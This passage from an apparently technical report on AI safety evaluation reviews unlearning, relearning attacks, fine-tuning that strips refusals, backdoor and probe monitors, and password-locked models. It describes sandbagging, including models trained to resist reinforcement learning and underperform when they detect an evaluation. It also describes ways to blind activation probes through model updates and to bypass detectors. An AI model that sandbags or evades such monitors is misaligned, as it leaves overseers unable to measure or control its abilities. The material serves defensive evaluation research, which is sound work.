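β is the noise scale, and λ ranges from 0, which leaves the weights unchanged, to 1, which replaces them entirely. Higher values of λ made the model more resistant to relearning, but repairing it took more compute. At the strongest setting, the model was as robust as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, but producing it took 60% to 80% as much compute, which amounts to retraining.

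A lighter version is closer to a small change. Lee and colleagues shrank the weights of Gemma-2-2B by a quarter, then repaired the model by training it on text amounting to 0.015% of its original training corpus. This slowed relearning on WMDP but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88%, and other methods balanced robustness and general ability about as well. Lee and colleagues suspect that more repair training would have helped, but that would again bring the amount of training closer to what a new model requires.

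Distillation makes most sense for a developer who already plans to do it for another reason. Companies often distil a large model into a smaller one that is cheaper to run, and unlearning before that step adds little cost. Distillation does not help a company that needs to put its current model back on sale within days.

### Minor components

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looked for a cause of relearning that a developer could fix with fine-tuning alone. It measured how the activations of Llama-3.1-8B vary across hazardous texts. A few directions, called the dominant components, account for most of the variation, and many minor components account for the rest. Standard unlearning mainly changes the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes.

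A simplified mathematical model of training gives the share of a change that an attacker reverses after *n* steps as roughly

$$1 - e^{-a\,\sigma^2 n}$$

where σ² is the variance along the component and *a* is a constant. Suppose *n* steps reverse 90% of the change along a dominant component. Along a component with a hundredth of the variance, the same steps reverse only about 2%, and the attacker needs a hundred times as many steps to reach 90%.

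Minor component unlearning (MCU) therefore removes the dominant components from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss. Xiao and colleagues combined it with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of some modules to be perpendicular to their original values. They also tested CIR, an existing method that filters dominant components out of the weight updates. For the attack, they used Deeb and Roger's method with held-out facts. The original model scored 57.6% on the WMDP cybersecurity questions and 65.1% on MMLU.

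| Method | MMLU | Cybersecurity, after unlearning | Cybersecurity, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU + MCU | 49.3% | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| RMU + CIR | 64.1% | 28.0% | 50.5% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 64.7% | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

After the attack, the model had about 91% of its original margin over chance with RMU alone and 20% with the best combination, which barely lowered its MMLU score. MCU accounts for only part of this improvement. Adding it to plain RMU lowered the relearned score by less than a point, and most of the improvement in MLP Breaking comes from the older CIR method.

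These are the most promising of the newer methods for a deployed model because they edit it without retraining. Mathematically, they seem to make an attack harder rather than impossible. Xiao and colleagues argue that the minor components would be hard to rebuild even with very long training, because the effects of training along those components cancel out across examples. An attack as long as those in *Deep Ignorance* would be a good test of this claim.

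*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj et al., 2026) surveys the field up to mid-2026. It distinguishes between suppressing an answer, weakening its internal representation, and true forgetting, which would make the model equivalent to one retrained without the material. None of the families of methods it reviews achieves true forgetting.

### Never learning it

*Deep Ignorance* tested the alternative of training new models from scratch on filtered data. Its 6.9-billion-parameter models were trained on 550 billion tokens after a filter removed documents related to biological threats. The strongest filter discarded about 8% of the pretraining documents. Even after an attacker fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the missing material, over 10,000 steps, they had less knowledge of it than an unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred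 steps. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles was enough to break circuit breakers, but it did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which is within reach of many small groups. The defence is strong compared with others, but a state could put far more resources into breaking it.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using knowledge supplied in the prompt. When a passage containing the answer came before the question, the filtered models used it about as readily as an ordinary model did. Adding circuit breakers stopped this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. A user who already has the right passage may not need a model to read it, though a more capable model could connect many passages that the user couldn't connect alone.

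*Deep Ignorance* suggests that the provider of a closed model could use this weakness by serving a filtered model to everyone and connecting it to a database of the missing knowledge only for trusted customers. A vaccine laboratory, for example, would regain access to virology knowledge without needing a separate set of weights.

The researchers also tried teaching models false biology in place of real biology. This worked no better than filtering and often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions, perhaps because text that merely sounded like biology helped them guess.

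### Unlearning only at run time

An operator can also leave the weights alone and interfere with the model's processing whenever a hazardous subject comes up. One way is a gated activation change. It works like conditional steering, but when the detector *g* finds the subject, the software replaces the activations *x* with the same kind of meaningless target that RMU uses:

$$x' = (1 - g(x))\,x + g(x)\,c\,u$$

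RMU behaves much like a gated change. Łucki and colleagues found that the edited model reacts sharply to certain keywords and then scrambles its activations for the rest of the text, as if training had built a detector and a switch into the weights. RMU's score of about 30% is therefore a fair guide to how a gated change with an equally good detector would perform.

Here too, the detector limits how well the gate works. Suppose a model scores 64.4% on hazardous questions normally and 25% when the gate closes. If the detector catches 95% of those questions, the model scores 27%. If an attacker can hide the subject from the detector half the time, it scores about 45%.

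Sparse autoencoders give the operator more precise controls. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's activations as a mixture of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features correspond to recognisable subjects, such as viruses. The operator can clamp a feature, forcing it to a fixed value. Conditional clamping does this only on relevant text. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) tested conditional clamping on a Gemma model with the 1,273 WMDP biology questions and part of MMLU, and concluded that it works for unlearning. The paper argues that RMU's changes to the weights are uninterpretable and take a lot of computation. With clamping, an auditor can at least see which features the operator chose.

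Learned prompts act even earlier, before the main model processes the input. In ECO, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2024, a small language model checks each prompt for the unlearned subject. If it finds the subject, the software adds carefully chosen noise to the numbers that represent the prompt. Łucki and colleagues acknowledge that ECO had the best WMDP results of any method at the time, but they refuse to call it unlearning. They consider it a safety filter that returns nonsense instead of a refusal, and they expect attackers to target the small detector instead of the main model.

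The dispute is partly about terminology, but the security concern is valid. How well run-time unlearning restricts chat users depends on its detector. It still applies to customers who fine-tune the model through the developer's service, although fine-tuning may shift the activations that the detector reads. Like other run-time controls, it cannot restrict anyone who holds the weights.

An operator who limits a model at run time can remove a mistaken limit in minutes and serve everybody with one set of weights. Li and colleagues suggested giving the public an unlearned model and approved researchers the original. With RMU, this requires running two models. With a run-time limit, the operator only has to switch the limit off for an approved account, much as Anthropic lifts classifiers for Mythos customers.

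### Facts and skills

Exploit writing is harder to separate from a model's other knowledge than a fact such as the year of a treaty. It relies mostly on abilities that are also used to repair software, such as reading code, reasoning about memory, and forming and testing a guess about a bug. A developer wants to keep all of these because customers pay for them.

WMDP's cybersecurity questions touch on such skills, since some require interpreting code or network data. RMU reduced scores on the cybersecurity questions to near chance. But Zephyr-7B had started at 44%, about what a model would score if it knew a quarter of the answers and guessed the rest, and choosing the right option takes far less skill than producing a working browser exploit. The edit also damaged ordinary computer security knowledge, as one would expect if that overlaps with hazardous knowledge.

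Lee and colleagues offer the best evidence that unlearning can remove a skill. They made an arithmetic model unlearn multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. The best method left it with 80% accuracy on the operations it was meant to keep and 1.3% on the others, and distillation then made the loss hard to reverse. RMU did worse on both, with 62% and 6.8%. Arithmetic is a favourable case, however. A developer can generate as many examples as needed and sort each one by its operation, whereas even Anthropic's classifiers had trouble distinguishing between demonstrating a flaw and exploiting it.

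There is also no good way to check the result. Deeb and Roger removed skill-based questions from their version of WMDP because practice on some coding problems helps with others, so the problems can't be split into independent parts. They name coding as an ability their test cannot cover. The oracle in Lee and colleagues' comparison would have to be an excellent programming model that had never learned to write exploits. Such a model might pick up the skill from a handful of examples, as a good human programmer can. Fast relearning would then not show whether the skill had been hidden or was just easy for a strong programmer to learn, and the attacker would regain it in either case.

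## Fine-tuning and continual learning: whether a ceiling survives changes to the model

A developer makes one version of a model unlearn a subject, or fits a probe to one version, and the test results apply to that version. In its June system card, for example, Anthropic evaluated the final snapshots of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unless it specified otherwise. But a deployed system keeps changing as customers fine-tune it, the developer updates it, and agents save notes and tools for later use. These changes can raise the system's ability, weaken its refusals or make its detectors less accurate.

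### What changes after release

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, surveyed 683 papers related to agents that change as they work. They divide the state of such an agent at time *t* into four parts:

$$S_t = (\Theta_t,\; M_t,\; T_t,\; W_t)$$

Θ stands for the model's weights, *M* for its memory, *T* for its tools and skills, and *W* for its workflows, which set the order of steps or divide work among several agents. The weights change when a customer fine-tunes the model or the developer trains it further. The memory changes when the agent saves a note for a later session. The agent gains a skill when it saves a program that worked, and it gains a workflow when it adopts a successful series of steps as a standard procedure.

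According to *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026), updating the weights after every session would cost too much, and fine-tuning on a few recent interactions tends to erode general abilities. Some agents therefore keep the weights frozen and learn by revising the software and notes around the model. An operator who checked only the weights would miss these changes.

How the developer should treat a change depends on who makes it. A user who fills a memory file or fine-tunes the model is making one of the attempts in *A*, so the developer should try such attempts before release. An operator who replaces the model or gives it a new tool creates a new system, and the old scores may no longer apply.

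### Saved notes in Slay the Spire

Anthropic had Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 play Slay the Spire, a deck-building card game, and gave them files where they could keep lasting notes. The notes, which did not change either model's weights, improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's, and Fable 5 reached the final act three times as often.

Testing a model without memory can therefore underestimate a system that has it, and the error may be larger for a stronger model. If notes raised Opus 4.8's score by 4 points, the same ratio would give Fable 5 a rise of 12. The comparison is relative, so it does not show how large either gain was. Success at a card game also may not carry over to hacking, although remembering what it has tried also helps an agent during a long attack.

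### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot control later changes to the model. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They imagined a skilled attacker who had millions of dollars to spend on computing and could collect specialist data, but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

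The researchers first trained the model not to refuse requests, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for chosen behaviour. Its refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general ability. For biology, they then trained it to browse the web, answer specialist questions (including WMDP's biology and chemistry sets), and find errors that another model had planted in laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

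OpenAI's four biology tests covered unwritten laboratory know-how, mistakes in published protocols, long answers about the stages of making a biological threat, and faults in protocols that do not appear online. OpenAI mainly compared the tuned gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse. The tuned model beat o3 by one point on unwritten know-how and did worse on the other three tests. On four further tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528, an open model, with browsing.

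On the long-answer questions, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused, while the tuned version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. Most of the improvement in biology came from ending refusals and adding the browser. The tuned model still did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols.

Training for cybersecurity raised scores on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and they stayed below o3's. On five simulated networks, every model scored 0% without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed mostly because it managed time poorly and used tools clumsily. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many tries on a private copy of some software, but repeated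 failures on a live system would risk detection.

OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that the tuned model did not reach the company's "High" risk level in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). That finding contributed to the decision to release.

The study estimated how much capability an attacker could get out of gpt-oss, but nothing in the published weights limits an attacker to that level. The true maximum may be higher than the estimate. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training dataset was small, that their tools were simple, and that further pretraining on the documents OpenAI had filtered out might have increased the model's capability. They also did not fine-tune the rival open models, so the comparison understates what an attacker could do with them.

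The estimate also becomes outdated, because anybody can apply a training method or dataset from 2026 to the same weights. A developer can repeat the test later and learn that the maximum has risen, but can no longer recall the model.

### Ordinary training, weaker refusals

A customer can weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to. Cao, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned eight open chat models on five harmless datasets (*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, 2026). Most runs trained only a small adapter, on 1,600 examples. Of the 138 tuned models, 84 complied with harmful requests at least 10 percentage points more often than the originals.

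Before tuning, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of the harmful requests. After adapter training on general or coding instructions, it complied with 34% to 59%, and after full fine-tuning, it complied with 54% to 84%. One version of Ministral-8B complied with 91.7%.

The type of data made a large difference, but a provider can't assume that a narrow, technical dataset is safe. Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions and answers, weakened refusals in all 21 adapter runs on the seven main models. School mathematics problems and medical exam questions usually changed compliance by only a few points, but the mathematics problems raised it by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that attacks on Llama 2 and Mistral also succeeded more often after training on the same mathematics problems.

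Compliance also depends on the random seed. When Cao and colleagues repeated a run with the same model and data but a different seed, compliance typically varied by 5 points and sometimes by as much as 26. Approving a dataset therefore does not guarantee that a particular model trained on it is safe.

*Unforgotten Safety* treats the loss as forgetting and tries methods that help a model keep what it has learned while it learns new things. Cao and colleagues' results suggest that "forgetting" only partly describes it. They fitted probes to each original model and applied them unchanged to its tuned versions. At the last token of the user's request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests as well as before in all 138 models. But slightly later, at the last token before the answer, the representations of harmful requests had moved towards those of harmless ones. The tuned models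 still represented the requests as harmful but refused fewer of them.

When a ceiling relies on refusals, ordinary fine-tuning can expose whatever ability they were hiding. The ceiling then depends on any other safeguards that remain.

### Checking customers' fine-tuning jobs

A company that sells fine-tuning can screen the training data, test the tuned model before anyone uses it, and monitor its use afterwards. Screening examples one by one can miss harmful training, because each example may look harmless by itself. Unintended damage is also hard to screen for. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that samples that look harmless but weaken safety are harder to stop than openly harmful ones, because they can evade filters.

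Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, combined the first two checks. They gave an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 the training data, the original model and the tuned model, and had it rate the risk of each fine-tune from 0 to 10. The agent audited eight harmful fine-tunes and five harmless ones, 20 times each. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the audits of harmless fine-tunes, it flagged 56.2% of the audits of harmful ones. An agent that could only run a standard safety test flagged 19.4%, and one that could only read the data flagged 23.1%. Seeing the data helped because the agent could then choose tests to suit it.

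The 1% figure comes from only 100 audits, 20 for each of five harmless models, so it represents a single false alarm. If the provider tolerated no false alarms, the agent with every tool would flag the model in only 6.2% of audits of harmful models, while one with fewer tools would do so in 45.3%. Which agent is better therefore depends on the result of one audit of a harmless model.

Even if the rates are right, most alarms would be false. If one job in a thousand is malicious, then among 100,000 jobs the auditor would catch about 56 of the 100 malicious ones and flag 999 of the others, so only about 5% of its alarms would be correct. That accuracy is good enough to choose jobs for human review but not to ban customers automatically. Some of the false alarms would still be useful, because non-malicious jobs can also weaken safeguards and the auditor sometimes noticed this.

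The provider can also keep monitoring a tuned model after approval. Egler and colleagues left this monitoring to later work, but a tuned model on the provider's servers can run behind the same classifiers as the original, and staff can review suspicious accounts.

### Watch the Weights

A monitor can look for signs of what a model learned in fine-tuning without seeing the training data. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, start by subtracting the original weights from the tuned ones, one matrix at a time:

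$$\Delta W = W_{\text{post}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

They then split the difference by singular value decomposition, the method that Rauba and colleagues used to rank the parts of a matrix:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each *u*ᵢ is a direction in the matrix's output, *v*ᵢ is the input direction that produces it, and σᵢ is the size of the change. Suppose fine-tuning changed a small matrix by

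$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -0.4 \\ 4 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The larger change has size 5 and points along *u*₁ = (0.6, 0.8), and the smaller has size 0.5 and points along *u*₂ = (−0.8, 0.6). Most of what the model learned in this matrix therefore pushes activations along *u*₁.

The monitor takes the 20 largest directions from each of two matrices in every layer. For each token, it computes the cosine similarity between the activations and each direction, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In the example, activations of (3, 4) score 1 on *u*₁, while activations of (4, −3) score 0. The monitor records the lowest and highest similarity in ordinary traffic and flags any input whose similarity falls outside this range. If ordinary traffic had stayed between −0.2 and 0.3 on *u*₁, the monitor would flag the first input and pass the second.

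Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models with backdoors, which drop their safeguards when a secret trigger appears in the prompt, and on models that had been made to forget a subject. The table shows how often the monitor had flagged prompts that contained the trigger or asked about the forgotten subject by the end of the model's answer, and how often it wrongly flagged ordinary conversations.

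| What fine-tuning had added | Detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, adapter training (five triggers) | 66.7% to 100% | 0.20% to 0.42% |
| Backdoor, full fine-tuning (three triggers) | 93.3% to 100% | 0.56% to 0.60% |
| Backdoor, reinforcement learning | 99.8% | 0.70% |
| Circuit breakers | 95.4% | 0.90% |
| Unlearning of Harry Potter | 91.0% | 1.79% |
| Unlearning of hazardous knowledge (RMU) | 36.2% | 0.74% |

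The 66.7% comes from one model whose trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in ordinary traffic. The monitor did much better with different trigger words. The other four adapter models all gave 100%. RMU, the case closest to a capability ceiling, gave by far the worst result.

After *n* ordinary inputs, the false-positive rate with *t* directions is at most about 2*t*/*n*. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the bound falls to 1% after about 256,000 inputs. A busy service would soon reach that number, but a small customer's private model might take months.

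The monitor also widens its range after each alarm. In the example, it would flag the activations of (3, 4) once and then treat a similarity of 1 as normal. An operator who wanted to catch every use of a backdoor would have to stop the range from widening after confirmed alarms. If the traffic that sets the initial range contained harmful inputs, the monitor would also accept later inputs like them.

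A flag shows only that an input strongly activates something that fine-tuning changed, which could be a backdoor or the customer's legitimate speciality. The monitor does not measure how well the model performs a dangerous task. It needs both the original and the tuned weights, and it can't detect changes in memory or tools. Removing the same directions from the activations can also undo a safeguard. Zhong and Raghunathan did this to a model treated with RMU and recovered 77% of its original biology performance.

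### Detectors that go out of date

Unlike this monitor, most probes do not adapt to a new model. A developer fits a probe to one version's activations, and further training can change those activations. Classifiers that read text are easier to reuse because they don't depend on a model's internals, but they can also go out of date. *AutoSpec* (2026) observes that fixed safety rules for agents become less accurate as operators change the model, tools and prompts, so they raise more false alarms or miss new hazards.

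*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measured the drift on two small open models. Duan trained probes for four subjects, including harmful requests and personal information, then applied them unchanged after 12 kinds of update. The main measure was AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and one that does no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5.

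Quantisation, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory, had little effect on the probes. AUC fell by 0.05 or more in 1% to 3% of cases, and no probe became unusable, which Duan defined as an AUC below 0.70. After fine-tuning, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, and 13.75% of the probes became unusable. Probes for personal information were affected most. New probes trained on the updated models recovered nearly all the loss, so the information was still in the activations, but the old probes no longer detected it correctly.

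A deployed probe can fail after an update even if its AUC is stable, because the update can shift scores relative to the probe's threshold. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for harmless requests and 3 for harmful ones. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless requests and 75% of harmful ones. If an update lowers every score by 1, AUC stays the same, but the old threshold flags only 37% of harmful requests. If the update instead raises every score by 1, the old threshold flags 9% of harmless requests.

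*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) found both kinds of failure in public model releases. Shire and Kim set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model. In 18 comparisons, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten, with the largest rise from 1.01% to 15.12%. It fell by more than half in one, an update of Mistral-7B-Instruct. There, the probe's detection of harmful prompts dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%, although its AUC barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973. Duan's criteria, which use only AUC, would have flagged none of the 18. Most of the large changes came from replacing a raw pretrained model with its chat version, which is a bigger change than a routine update, but the Mistral case was an ordinary new release.

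Where a probe reads may explain why AUC fell so often in Duan's tests and so little in Shire and Kim's. Duan's probes read the last token of the formatted prompt, roughly where Cao and colleagues found the drift, while Shire and Kim averaged over many tokens. In Cao and colleagues' models with weakened refusals, a probe using the old threshold typically missed 39% of harmful requests when it read just before the answer, but at most 3% when it read at the end of the request.

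Probes at the end of the request, the steadier position, miss many harmful requests from unfamiliar sources. Even before any fine-tuning, they flagged only 27% to 51% of these, while probes just before the answer flagged 97% to 99%. But the later probes also flagged 47% to 83% of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 1% to 6% for the earlier ones. An operator could use both and recheck the later probes after every update. In a two-stage design like Fable 5's cyber classifier, a request that the probe misses never reaches the second stage.

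Repairing probes after a model changes often takes little effort. Duan used unlabelled prompts to map the new activations back towards the old ones, and restored all 111 of the probes that needed it in a targeted test. However, he judged success by AUC, which doesn't depend on the probe's threshold. Shire and Kim found that one version of this repair left the false-positive rate well off target in every case they tried. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the rate back to about 1% in all nine cases in their first set. The operator has to protect those prompts, because when 1% of them were replaced by harmful ones, the probe caught less than 2% of harmful requests at the new threshold.

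### Agents that keep learning

An agent that learns from its own work may change without anyone treating the change as an update. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an agent that saves highly rated interactions and consults them when a similar task comes up. If it once earned a high rating by skipping a security check, it may skip the check again. It can also build or download a tool for one job and reuse it where the tool is unsafe.

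*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that accumulated memory alone can erode an agent's safety. In one scenario, safety was stable until round 60 and then collapsed, which suggests that a single experience can cause the change. In *MemEvoBench* (2026), attacks succeeded much less often when the researchers removed the memory. But deleting a memory may not be enough if the agent has already built a skill or workflow from it.

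Researchers have started to build supervisors for such agents. *ANCHOR* (2026) used a separate language model to give feedback during self-training, which reduced the loss of safety in two open-source systems while largely preserving their abilities. *SafeCoEvo* (2026) lets safeguards learn from experience after deployment, on the grounds that most stay fixed. A safeguard that learns may keep up with the agent better, but it is also another changing part to test.

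Very little of this has been measured over time. Chen and colleagues found that most work deals with what enters an agent's memory, when the agent uses it and how to contain the immediate harm. Evidence on agents that keep adapting after a repair is sparse. The experiments above mainly count refusals and successful attacks, but a ceiling test would need to measure the agent's best score on dangerous tasks repeatedly as its memory and tools grew over months of real use. There is hardly any public evidence of that kind.

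### When to test again

Duan recommends rechecking probes after any fine-tuning, with spot checks after quantisation. The other results support a broader rule that also covers refusals and ability:

| Change | What to test | When |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | Probe thresholds, with a few refusal tests | Before release |
| Fine-tuning, by the developer or a customer | Refusals, thresholds and detection of known harmful requests | Before anyone uses each tuned model |
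| New model version | All of these, plus best performance on dangerous tasks | Before release |
| New tool, memory feature or larger token budget | Best performance with the new resource | Before customers get it |
| Growing memory or skills | Refusals and best performance, using the agent's current files | After a set number of sessions, and after any incident |
| New attack or training method | Best performance of the unchanged system | When the method becomes known |

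The interval between tests is hard to choose for learning agents. With tests every 50 rounds, the agent that collapsed at round 60 would have passed at round 50 and worked unsafely until round 100. Testing every ten rounds would shorten that period to ten rounds at most, but would require five times as many tests. Continuous monitoring has to cover the time between tests.

The operator should also keep a private set of known harmful requests, sorted by category of harm. In Shire and Kim's experiments, an attacker who controlled an update could make a probe miss one category while its overall AUC and estimated false-positive rate looked normal. Checking the probe on held-out harmful prompts from each category caught every such case, though the researchers designed this check after seeing the attack.

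Rechecking a detector costs very little. Running 1,000 stored prompts of 200 tokens each through a model at Fable 5's launch price would cost $2. Generating short answers to the 288 harmful requests that Cao and colleagues used would cost about $2 more, plus grading. Duan trained a predictor to identify the probes most likely to fail, but at these prices an operator may as well recheck them all.

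Tests of best performance cost far more. Ten attempts at AISI's range The Last Ones, at about $85 each, cost about $850 before staff time. A provider with 1,000 fine-tuning jobs a day could run the cheap checks on every job for about $4,000 a day, but ten range attempts per job would cost about $850,000. It would have to reserve the range attempts for new model versions, jobs an auditor had flagged, and a random sample of the rest.

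## Verification: password-locked models and elicitation tests

Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 episodes on ExploitBench. To rely on that figure, a regulator would also need separate evidence on whether a better attack would have got through more often, whether Anthropic is serving the same configuration it tested, and whether the people using the less restricted Mythos 5 are the ones Anthropic approved.

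### Hiding an ability on purpose

Testers usually can't measure an elicitation gap because they don't know the model's true ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, got around this by hiding an ability themselves. They fine-tuned a model to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. The share they recovered is

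$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{s_{\text{elicited}} - s_{\text{locked}}}{s_{\text{password}} - s_{\text{locked}}}$$

If a model scores 10% when locked, 50% with the password and 46% after elicitation, the testers have recovered 90% of the hidden ability.

Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the locked ability when the task called for a long answer, such as a program or a mathematical solution. MMLU's multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from. Demonstrations from one subject usually unlocked the others too, even when each subject had its own password.

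Poor demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, worked less well. The locked models did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their own ability, and adding more demonstrations didn't help. This is a problem for testing frontier models, because testers may not be able to write demonstrations as good as the model's best work. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

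Testers who can't demonstrate a task may still be able to recognise correct answers and reward them through reinforcement learning. This recovered most of the ability in coding, but it depends on the locked model sometimes succeeding by itself. One method generated 640 solutions per round and trained the model on the best 64. A model that solves one problem in ten would produce about 64 correct solutions per round, while one that solves one in 10,000 would produce none in about 94% of rounds, leaving nothing correct to reinforce. Results were worse in competition mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a model that could solve very little.

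### Harder locks

In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to resist reinforcement learning. One version of Qwen3-14B passed about 65% of the tests on a set of programming tasks, but only about 20% when the prompt contained a sign of a safety evaluation. Reinforcement learning recovered a weakly locked version's ability but had little effect on a strongly locked one. In a biology test, a locked model got worse under training that rewarded correct answers, but improved on the same kind of question outside the evaluation setting.

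Supervised fine-tuning still fully restored the strongly locked programming model's performance, using about 100 training steps on filtered solutions from a smaller model. A developer who reports finding no dangerous ability with reinforcement learning should therefore also report the results of fine-tuning on demonstrations.

Fine-tuning can fail as well. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues compared elicitation methods on models with hidden abilities and, by Jang and colleagues' account, found fine-tuning generally the most effective. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, tested the same two kinds of lock, one using a password and the other adding circuit breakers. They got quite different results on Mistral models:

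| Elicitation method | Password, base model | Password, chat model | Circuit breakers, base model | Circuit breakers, chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the answer for the model | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Random noise in the weights | 15.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning an adapter | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
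| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Training a few attention heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

The last row shows the researchers' own method, which adjusts attention heads, the components that carry information between the words of a text. They compared how the heads' activity varied together in honest and sandbagging conditions, then trained small adjustments to the heads whose links to other heads had weakened most.

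On the password-locked models, worked examples in the prompt did better than either kind of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning results also varied widely between runs. Full fine-tuning of the password-locked base model averaged 28%, with a spread of 17 points over five runs. A tester who ran one method once could easily have missed most of the ability. The best attempt defines the ceiling, so a test report should give the highest score from repeated runs of several methods.

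Testers could also calibrate their methods by locking a copy of the model they are evaluating. If they recover only half of an ability they know is there, they should put little trust in a low score on the original. Recovering all of it would be weaker evidence about their methods than falling short, because artificial locks may be easier to open than natural ones. Greenblatt and colleagues found that small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards.

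### Tampering as a stress test

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tests language models by changing their weights or activations, which is meant to be a harsher test than they will face in use. If this tampering always recovers at least as much capability as the best prompt would, a low score after tampering means that no prompt can produce a high one, including prompts that nobody has thought of yet.

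One study tested 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had undergone unlearning of hazardous biology. On 64 of them, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks. UK AISI then contributed a private attack that the rest of the research team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models.

The inference is useful but not guaranteed. The best possible attack with access to the weights is at least as strong as the best possible prompt, but testers can measure only the tampering attacks they try, and a prompt may outperform those. Even on the original Llama model, before any unlearning, the best prompt attack scored 75% on the biology questions, while the best tampering attack scored 71%.

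The inference is most likely to fail when a prompt supplies something that tampering does not. For example, a textbook passage can help a model that never learned the subject, as it did for the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*. Tampering can also damage a model so badly that its score falls. Training a model specifically to resist fine-tuning may lower its score after tampering without making it safer against prompts. All 65 models came from one small model, so the pattern may not hold for others.

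A high score after tampering does not mean that prompts can achieve the same score. The RMU-treated version's score rose from 26% to 57% after tampering, but only to 34% with the best prompt attack.

*TamperBench* (2026) gives testers a shared framework of fine-tuning attacks, defences and standard scoring. It measures general ability as well as harmfulness, so testers can see when an attack has simply broken the model.

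### Finding an ability or teaching it

As with unlearning, a developer may object that a fine-tuning test taught the model the dangerous skill. The amount of training needed helps settle this. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Donoway and colleagues, found that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. If each parameter takes 16 bits, 100 of them hold 200 bytes, about two lines of text. That is too little to hold a chemistry course, so most of the knowledge must already have been in the model.

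*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) measures the information that a model absorbs in training. Let *L*ᵢ be its prediction error at training example *i* and *L*\* its final error on new examples. The excess description length is the area between the training curve and the final error, roughly

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_i (L_i - L^*)$$

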